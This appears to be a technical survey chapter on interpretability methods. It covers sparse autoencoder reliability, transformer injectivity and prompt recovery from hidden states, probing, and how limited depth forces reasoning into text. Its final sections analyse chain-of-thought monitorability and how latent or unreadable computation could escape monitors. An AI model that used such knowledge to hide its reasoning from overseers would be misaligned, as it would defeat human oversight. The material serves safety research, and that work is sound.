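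Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched latents between the two dictionaries twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared 42% of them, while those trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared 30%.

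Among nine sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of an average autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear explanations, so they were not all noise. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more latents across seeds, and earlier studies of small autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. But agreement between seeds doesn't show that the latents are correct, since a penalty that favors a "blue square" latent could favor it with every seed.

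Since the language model was fixed, these differences come from the autoencoder alone. Whether different language models share features is a separate question. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders with similar performance don't necessarily learn similar features.

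### Autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge a dictionary by automated interpretability scores. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes an explanation of what the latent responds to. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active, and the score measures how good the predictions are.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that the transformer has learned something. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. They also made two random versions of each trained model. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In the other, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings and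 unembedding. They also used Pythia's own weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

To score a latent, they gave the language model texts with some tokens marked and asked it to decide, from the explanation, which markings were correct. They did this for 100 latents per autoencoder. For the largest model, the results were:

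| Transformer | Interpretability score | Tokens that activate a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | More varied in later layers |
| Random weights | Overlaps with trained | Mostly one or a few different tokens |
| Trained, with new random embeddings each time | Near chance | Varied in all layers |

In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens gave similar results for the two models tested this way.

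The architecture partly explains this. Even with random weights, each token has its own embedding, and the residual sum carries that vector forward. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent that responds to a single word. In the untrained Pythia 6.9B, one latent responded to "papers", a pattern that is easy to explain and predict. In the control, a word no longer has a consistent vector, and the scores drop sharply. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random layers only preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

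A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the latents reflect learned computation. Many latents from trained models may still reflect it, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not rule this out.

### Random dictionaries on trained models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder instead. In the third, called "soft-frozen," they let the decoder directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

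They trained these autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. One of their tests was causal editing. It takes a sentence such as "Paris is in France", replaces some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The results below come from two autoencoder designs and several sparsity levels, so we can compare scores within a row but not between rows:

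| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | — |
| Finding a concept with one latent | 0.70 | — | 0.70 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The third row weakens the usual interpretation the most. The test picks the latent that best matches a concept, such as positive sentiment, from tens of thousands. Among that many random directions, at least one will correlate with almost any concept.

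The soft-frozen results are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen dictionary is better described as half learned than as random. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a direction it has learned. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02.

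### Do better tests solve the problem?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these scores are poor measures, and that better ones separate learned from random structure. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that support this reply. One found clearly higher interpretability scores for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one. The other found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones.

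Heap and colleagues' own measure of how varied a latent's tokens are also separates trained from random transformers. But the control would score high on this measure alone, because its latents respond to varied tokens without any pattern. The measure has to be combined with the interpretability score, since only trained models given normal text had latents that were both varied and easy to explain. Even this combination might not detect a random dictionary. One latent that Korznikov and colleagues display from their frozen versions responded to "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which covers many different words.

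The informative causal test compares a learned dictionary with a random one for the same trained model. A random transformer would be too easy a comparison, because it can't correctly output which country Paris is in. There is no answer to edit, so any success on a trained model would beat it. When the dictionaries are compared, the reply is partly right. Learned directions do help, since the fully frozen decoder scored clearly lower on causal editing. But the soft-frozen dictionary, whose directions had to stay within 37 degrees of random starting points, did just as well as the fully trained one. The test can therefore show that a dictionary has learned something useful, but not that it has found the model's own features.

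To test that directly, we need data whose features we know. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it reconstructed about 67% of the variance. TopK's result shows that an autoencoder could learn the correct decomposition from this data, but BatchTopK's training produced a different one.

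When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This test is harsh, because so many features in only 100 dimensions interfere strongly. But rare features matter for safety. If a model represents deception in only a few of the texts used to train the autoencoder, the autoencoder can reconstruct almost everything well without learning a latent for deception. Failing to find that latent is then poor evidence that the model has no deception feature.

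## Whether a hidden state retains the whole prompt

When a sparse autoencoder or a probe fails to find a feature, either the tool missed it or the model's state no longer contained the information. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues nearly rules out the second explanation in exact arithmetic. For almost all weights, no two prompts produce the same final-layer vector at the last token, which we will call the last state. The map from prompts to last states is therefore injective, so the last state determines every token of the prompt.

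A hidden state can retain the whole prompt even though normalization discards the length of a vector and attention replaces many vectors with a weighted average. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many possible prompts, and there are infinitely many vectors, so each prompt can have its own.

### The proof

Let $r_\theta(s)$ be the last state for prompt $s$ and weights $\theta$. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, define

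$$D(\theta)=\|r_\theta(s)-r_\theta(s')\|^2.$$

The prompts collide exactly where $D(\theta)=0$. The proof shows that these weights have measure zero:

1. $D$ is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Exponentials, matrix products, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and normalization with $\varepsilon>0$ all have this property. Sums, products, quotients and compositions preserve it.
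2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. ReLU isn't analytic, and it is zero for all negative numbers without being zero everywhere.
3. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights with $D>0$. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, we can make every layer write nothing. The last state is then the last token's embedding plus its position vector, and we can choose these to differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, we let one head attend from the last position almost entirely to the first difference and copy the token there.
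4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero.

Random initialization therefore avoids collisions with probability one, but training could still lead to them. For example, with the loss $\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 1, gradient descent replaces every $\theta$ with $\theta-\theta=0$. If the model had a collision at $\theta=0$, every training run would produce that collision.

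Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for step sizes $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the weights still avoid collisions with probability one after any finite number of gradient steps. The determinant $\det(I-\eta\nabla^2\mathcal L)$ measures how much a step on the loss $\mathcal L$ stretches or shrinks volume. When all weights are zero, it equals $(1-\eta^2\|w\|^2)^d$, where $w$ is the difference between the uniform distribution over tokens and the target distribution. This value is positive because $\|w\|<1$. Since the determinant is a real-analytic function of the weights and isn't zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Outside that set, a step can't flatten a region of positive volume into the measure-zero collision set.

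von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and states it as a dichotomy. For a given architecture and layer, either almost all weights keep all prompts apart, or none do.

Little in the argument is specific to transformers. It needs finitely many inputs, analytic dependence on the weights and one separating example for each pair, so it also covers many recurrent networks. Even a state consisting of a single number can be injective. Suppose the tokens are the digits 1 to 9, and the state is

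$$x_i=0.1\,x_{i-1}+t_i.$$

The prompt 3, 7, 2 produces the states 3, 7.3 and 2.73, so the last state contains the whole prompt in reverse. Rounding that state to one decimal place loses the 3. Injectivity therefore doesn't guarantee that a later layer could read the prompt from the state, or that rounding would preserve the prompt.

### Which models meet the conditions

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 widely used models, and all were real-analytic. Their list includes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, but the router in these models is not analytic. It sends each token to the experts with the highest scores, so a tiny change in the weights can change which experts the token goes to and make the output jump.

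We can repair the argument for random initialization. If we fix which experts process each token of the two prompts, $D$ is analytic again, and the separating example still works because its experts output zero. There are finitely many patterns of expert choices, and each gives collisions only on a set of measure zero, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. The same reasoning covers ReLU if we fix which neurons are active. A proof for training would also have to handle the extra loss terms that developers often use to balance the load between experts.

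Position encoding is a more serious problem because the proof assumes learned position vectors, as in GPT-2, while most recent models use rotary encoding. Rotary models add no position vectors, so Gu and colleagues' result about repeated tokens applies to them. Without a start token, a rotary model has the same last state for "the the" and "the the the" whatever its weights, so it cannot be injective on all prompts.

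A start token removes this collision. If a head attends equally to all positions, the start token gets a third of the attention with two copies of "the" and a quarter with three. Other pairs of prompts would need a new separating example, because the published one uses position vectors to mark the token that the head copies.

Windowed attention can also break injectivity. If all 36 layers of a model attended only to the last 128 tokens, the last state could depend on at most $36\cdot127+1=4{,}573$ tokens, and changing an earlier token would not affect it, whatever the weights. Models like gpt-oss avoid this limit by alternating windowed layers with full-attention layers.

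The proof covers gradient descent on the full data or in batches. Von Strauss extends it to any update that doesn't shrink a region of positive volume to zero volume, and argues that an idealized Adam qualifies if we treat its running averages as coordinates alongside the weights. This argument has a gap because developers normally start those averages at exactly zero, so the starting point has no probability density in the combined space of weights and averages. The extension also excludes gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, and low-precision updates.

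### Searching for collisions and recovering prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared all pairs, about five billion, in GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories 33M. Four of these models use rotary encoding, and for them the test provides evidence separate from the theorem. The researchers found no collisions, which they defined as two states within $10^{-6}$ of each other. In the four models other than GPT-2 and Gemma 3, the smallest distance between two states ranged from 0.001 to 0.029 in the first layer and from 0.62 to 9.02 in the last.

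They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and compared the resulting states. In Gemma 3 1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the model's states. It relies on the causal mask, which makes the state at position $t$ depend only on token $t$ and the tokens before it. SIPIT finds the token that produces the observed state at position 1, then keeps that token while it tries candidates for position 2, and continues this way to the end of the prompt. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, it needs at most $T|V|$ attempts. It also tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates.

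SIPIT recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average when it used gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try first, and 3,890 seconds when it tried them in random order. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with four-bit weights, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

SIPIT needs the states at every position in some layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone also determines the prompt, but finding a 20-token GPT-2 prompt from it by trial would take up to $50{,}257^{20}\approx10^{94}$ attempts, compared with about a million for SIPIT. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from the last state alone to future work. They argue that systems that store or transmit hidden states should treat them as user text under data-protection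 rules. The experiments support this for states stored at every position, but less directly for a single stored vector.

### Rounding and long prompts

A state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of $2^{17}$ tokens, there are $2^{17n}$ prompts of length $n$. At 3,856 tokens there are $2^{65{,}552}$ prompts, more than the number of possible states. At any length above 3,855 tokens, some different prompts must therefore produce the same state, whatever the weights.

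Most of these prompts are meaningless strings. But if ordinary text carries about 2.5 bits per token, as Llama 2 7B's perplexity of 5.47 suggests, ordinary texts must also start to collide somewhere beyond about 27,000 tokens. A model can still use long texts because later tokens can attend to the states at all earlier positions.

Rounding can cause collisions much earlier. If the two closest states are a distance $m$ apart, rounding can merge them only if it moves one of them by at least $m/2$. With a step size of $\delta$ in each coordinate, rounding moves a $d$-dimensional vector by at most $\sqrt d\,\delta/2$, so it cannot merge any states if the step size is below $m/\sqrt d$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest last-layer distance is 0.62, which puts this limit at about 0.01.

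Von Strauss rounded the stored states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for up to 100,000 texts and found no collisions at eight bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs at four bits. The test was harsh because the largest entry in each layer set the step size for all coordinates. When only the weights are rounded, the model still computes its activations at higher precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with four-bit weights, and the distances between states were larger than before rounding.

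Some prompts have nearly identical hidden states even without coarse rounding. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. It proves that the two last states become arbitrarily close as the text grows, if the influence of position fades to zero with distance.

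Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens, and a text has 99 other tokens followed by a single "1". Adding another "1" raises the share of attention on that digit from 1% to about 2%. With 9,999 other tokens, the share rises only from 0.01% to about 0.02%. In BF16, neighboring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so a change this small can be lost to rounding when the head's output is added to the residual stream. The last token must be the same in both texts because the residual connection would otherwise keep their states different.

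This doesn't contradict injectivity, because the distance can be positive at every length and still approach zero. The theorem doesn't cover rotary models, because the rotation angle doesn't fade with distance, but Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, which uses rotary encoding. They asked the model to count a string of ones. Once the string had about 50 digits, adding another one changed the last-layer state by close to the smallest difference the number format can represent. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in ordinary text also fit the pattern. They were typically code snippets that differed only in the number of line breaks at the end, though the distance between their states was still greater than 1.

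Barbero and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how sensitive the last state is to each token. They treat the attention weights as constants and sum over all paths from the token to the last position. With two layers and three tokens, the first token has three such paths and the last has only one. Because this is only an upper bound, a token with many paths can still have little effect.

A model may also give a wrong answer while the information is still available. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did considerably better when given a hint that the digit might not be a 1, so the model could still use the zero.

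### Present, accessible and used

If the last state determines the prompt, it also determines everything the model computes from the prompt and every property of the prompt, such as its language or whether it contains a false statement. In exact arithmetic, the same is true of almost every untrained model. We therefore learn little about any one property or model by asking whether a state contains some information, since the answer is nearly the same for all of them.

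An experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues shows how much a state can contain without affecting the next word. They put 10,000 random excerpts from Wikipedia in front of the phrase "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was always "dog", but in each of the three models they tested, no two excerpts produced the same last state.

A successful probe shows that a reader of a particular kind can extract the property. A failed probe doesn't show that the property is absent, because another reader might succeed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make information relative to the reader. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that a state $X$ gives about a property $Y$ is the reduction in the best loss that the family can achieve:

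$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log_2 f(Y)]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log_2 f(Y\mid X)].$$

The first term is the loss without access to the state. If $\mathcal V$ contains all possible predictors, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

In the earlier example, two features are stored as $(a,b)$, and no linear classifier can tell whether they agree. If each is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $Y$ is whether they agree, then $(a,b)$ carries 1 bit of Shannon information about $Y$ but 0 bits of linearly usable information. Once an MLP has written the product $ab$ to its own coordinate, the linearly usable information is also 1 bit. Computation can never increase Shannon information, but, as Xu and colleagues emphasize, it can create usable information. Probe results can therefore improve from one layer to the next because the model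 has made a property easier to read, even though the property was present all along.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to comparing models. It separates what two representations encode from how they encode it, and the choice of predictors determines which geometric differences count.

The gap between present and usable information can be large. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze small transformers and trained a second network to reconstruct 512 tokens from the last state alone:

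| Frozen transformer | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.67% |
| Trained to predict the next token | 5.01% |
| Trained to reconstruct its input | 33.5% |

Lack of space doesn't explain the low figures. With a vocabulary of about 8,000, 512 tokens need about 6,650 bits, while a state with 512 entries holds 8,192 bits even at 16 bits per entry. Badger argues that predicting the next token usually requires only a few earlier tokens, so training does little to make the model keep the rest in recoverable form. A stronger decoder might recover more of the prompt.

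Even an accessible property may have no influence on the model's behavior. Suppose the stream stores a quantity twice, as $(c,c)$, and later layers read only the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate is perfect, but the model never uses what it reads. To detect this, we have to intervene. We can take the state $\tilde x$ from a prompt with a different value of $c$ and patch only its component along the probe's direction $v$, a vector of length 1:

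$$x'=x+\big((\tilde x-x)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

The output changes with $v=(0,1)$ but not with $v=(1,0)$, although both probes are equally accurate. In a real model, a researcher should also make changes of the same size in random directions, since any large enough change can disturb the output. A patch can also create a state that no prompt produces, in which case the output may not reflect how the model normally works.

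Another test is to erase the direction by subtracting $(x\cdot v)v$ from the state. This removes what the probe reads but almost never the information, because erasing $v$ gives two prompts the same state only if their states differed only along $v$. If later layers read both copies of $c$, erasing one may leave the output unchanged, just as backup heads can hide the effect of removing a head. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. Fitting a new probe to what remains and repeating the test can uncover further copies, but only those that this kind of probe can read.

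## Finite depth and the need to reason in text

A hidden state can retain the whole prompt, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to compute anything from it. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This is the main architectural reason to expect that a model's chain of thought contains reasoning a monitor can check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in such monitoring but warns that it may be fragile.

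### Why late results have to pass through text

In a standard transformer with $L$ layers, layer $l$ at position $i$ takes as input only the outputs of layer $l-1$ at position $i and earlier positions. Each step of the computation therefore moves up one layer, whether or not it also moves to a later token, so a chain of steps from the embeddings to the output has at most $L$ steps.

Generating more tokens does not lengthen the chain of sequential computation that runs through attention. When the model processes token 500, layer 10 can use stored vectors from token 1, but only those based on what layer 9 computed at that token. A result from layer 40 at token 1 therefore can't reach layer 10 at token 500 through attention.

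A later layer's output can reach an earlier layer only through a sampled token. The last layer determines the probabilities of the next token, and the embedding of the sampled token enters the first layer. Any chain of computation longer than $L$ layers must therefore pass through at least one written token, whatever the weights are. A token from a vocabulary of $2^{17}$ carries at most 17 bits, far fewer than the 65,536 that a state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can carry.

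Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row, gives a long list of swaps, and asks for the final order. A model that writes down the new order after each swap only has to carry out one swap at a time, while a model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its $L$ layers.

The layers could combine the swaps in pairs rather than in order, since two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement. They could then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds, and a trillion would take forty. Limited depth therefore forces a model to write out intermediate steps only if the problem has no such shortcut, or if the input is very long for the number of layers.

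### What complexity theory proves

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input length $n$ grows, and that the model stores each number with on the order of $\log n$ bits. The proof replaces each operation in the transformer, including attention's sum over $n$ positions, with a threshold circuit of fixed depth.

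The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to $\log n$. Most complexity theorists believe NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem at every length in a single pass.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), the same two researchers let the model write tokens before it answers:

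| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only slightly more |
| About $n$ | All problems that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows assume a slightly more flexible normalization than real models have, and idealized attention that averages over only the highest-scoring positions. They show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

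If the conjecture about NC¹ is true, any model that solves the cup problem at all lengths has to reason in text. The theorems assume a fixed number of layers and inputs of unlimited length, so they don't determine the length at which a particular model would start to fail without text. They also concern the hardest inputs, and a model might answer most others correctly without writing anything.

### Opaque serial depth

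Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, replace these asymptotic statements with a number for each model. They describe a network as a circuit of simple gates. A gate can add, multiply or take the maximum of two numbers, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits compute the same function, so they define the depth of a network with weights $\theta$ by the shallowest one:

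$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\text{Length}(P).$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights, and $P$ over the paths in $C$. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table could replace a very deep network.

Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest piece of computation between points marked as interpretable, such as the tokens of the prompt and every sampled token.

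Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but the network's own circuit provides an upper bound. Since a gate adds only two numbers, adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

| Part | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
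| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

With 4,096 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take 12 rounds, and the total depth would be 29. Depth therefore grows much more slowly than width. The bound can also be far higher than the depth a computation needs. For example, without the ReLUs, this network would multiply its input by a single number, which takes one gate.

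For Google's Gemma 3 models, with $T$ tokens of context, they obtained these bounds by hand:

| Model | Bound | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370+8\log_2T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036+10\log_2T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482+16\log_2T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322+20\log_2T$ | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling its context adds 20 steps.

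An upper bound on depth can support the claim that a model can't do more than a certain amount of unwritten serial work. It's less useful for ranking models, because the model with the higher bound may not be the deeper one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded from their automated calculations that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones. But Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later used an open-source analyzer and reported, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter version.

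Serial depth also does not measure parallel work. At every token, a model can run a huge number of short computations at once, and none of them has to appear in the text.

### How depth grows in other designs

In a transformer, each attention step sums $T$ terms and each matrix product sums $D$ terms, where $D$ is the width of the stream. A layer therefore has a depth of order $\log T+\log D$. Other designs can have much longer paths of computation that don't pass through written text. The last column below gives orders of magnitude for 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, leaving out constant factors.

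| Design | Order of growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ | 1,700 |
| Transformer that runs every layer twice | $2L(\log T+\log D)$ | 3,400 |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ | 1,200,000 |
| Transformer with 1,000 unreadable latent thoughts | $1000\,L(\log T+\log D)$ | 1,700,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive the formulas for the transformer and the recurrent network. In a recurrent network, each layer passes its state from one token to the next, so a path of computation can run through the whole text, as well as through the layers, without being written out.

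In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of sampling a token. If we can't read these vectors, each latent thought adds a full forward pass to the serial computation the model can do without readable output. A memory that stores unreadable content between tasks removes the limit on this computation, because any amount of earlier computation could have produced that content.

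The bound for recurrent networks is too pessimistic for some of them. Suppose a layer updates its state linearly, $s_i=s_{i-1}A_i+b_i$, and $A_i$ and $b_i$ don't depend on the state. Two updates then combine into one of the same form:

$$s_{i+1}=s_{i-1}\,(A_iA_{i+1})+(b_iA_{i+1}+b_{i+1}).$$

As with the cups, we can combine the updates in pairs, so 100,000 of them take only 17 rounds. Many linear attention layers have this form. A hybrid model made mostly of such layers is therefore much shallower than the table suggests, even though it carries a state from token to token.

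Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, run some layers several times on the same token. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which applies its 22 layers twice. Its computation is as deep as a 44-layer model's, but it stores only 22 layers of weights. Similarly, GLM-5.4 repeats 28 layers, which raises its depth from 78 to 106.

Looping multiplies the depth by a fixed factor only if each pass keeps its own stored vectors. If the passes shared one store, and the first pass on a new token read vectors from the last pass on the previous token, late results could reach early layers without passing through text. The path of computation that bypasses text would then grow with every token. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing stored vectors but got worse results, so they released the version with separate ones.

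The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, adds such a connection by mixing the final hidden state of the previous token into the input for the next. Raschka notes that a one-billion-parameter base model of this kind wrote shorter reasoning on math problems without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after instruction tuning.

### Which steps count as interpretable

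The definition of opaque serial depth depends on which steps count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a step, or by considering what training optimized the step to do. A step trained to imitate human text is more likely to be readable.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the nonprofit Redwood Research, turn the question about training into a rule. They count a step as interpretable, or "natural-language-rooted", if it meets four requirements:

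| Requirement | What would violate it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output at this step | A hidden state inside the network |
| The possible outputs got their meanings from pretraining | New abstract tokens, or vectors in place of tokens |
| The model still treats the outputs as the same kind of data | Text trained to encode another model's activations |
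| Training sends no gradient back through the step | Thoughts adjusted to suit the next pass |

Code, images and audio count as human-understandable, and so do markers with an assigned meaning, such as the end of a text. A step still counts after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the text becomes illegible in practice. The rule is designed this way so that a developer can calculate the measure, called NLS depth, before training begins. As a result, a model can have a low NLS depth and still write reasoning that nobody can follow. A shallow model might also learn skills from the outputs of a much deeper one, so Sheffield and colleagues ask developers to disclose that kind of training too.

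They also allow more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ gates. The small MLP above has one input and one output, so a single gate can replace it, and its depth falls from 9 to 1. Depths under the two definitions are therefore not comparable. Across open-weight models, NLS depth correlated strongly with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

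DiffusionGemma shows how much depends on this decision. This Google model does not write one token after another. It fills a canvas with random tokens and then revises all of them together, in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector

$$s_i=\sum_vP_i(v)\,e_v,$$

which averages the embeddings of all possible tokens by their predicted probability. For a context of 256,000 tokens, Engels and colleagues calculated these bounds:

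| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the state between steps is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which reduces it to about a third.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors contain hidden information by limiting what the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens, or of tokens above 3%, and made the rest uninformative. Scores on coding, math and science benchmarks did not fall. On 800 user prompts, most tokens that passed the probability threshold were guesses at the final text: the final token itself, a token from a nearby position, or a word with a similar meaning. The eight most likely tokens included many unrelated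 words, because the model often gave one token nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does not rely on an elaborate hidden code, at least in these tasks. It isn't proof, because the limited vectors still contain exact probabilities, which could carry information that the words don't show. In separate tests, DiffusionGemma's outputs were about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's.

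The two approaches to interpretability may give different answers for DiffusionGemma. Redwood's rule excludes designs that feed mixtures of embeddings back into the model and, read strictly, seems to exclude DiffusionGemma's vectors too. Engels and colleagues reached their answer by experiment, so it applies to this model as trained. They warn that extensive reinforcement learning could make a similar model's states much harder to read.

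### What makes the text readable

The depth limit forces some information through tokens, but it does not determine what the tokens mean. Suppose we shuffle the vocabulary of a model that reasons in clear English, reordering the rows of $W_E$ and the columns of $W_U$ in the same way. The new model has the same architecture and depth and performs the same computation, but every word now stands for some other word. The model still has to write out its reasoning as before, but the text is unreadable. Therefore, no theorem about the architecture can guarantee that reasoning is legible.

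Pretraining gives words their usual meanings, because a model trained to predict human text has to use "seven" roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasoning that leads to a good score, whether or not a person could follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pretraining still shapes chains of thought more than reinforcement learning does, but note that this could change as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

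Legible text can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If a problem is easy enough for one pass, the model can have the answer before it writes anything, and the text may only justify that answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks", so their argument doesn't cover harmful behavior that takes little serial reasoning.

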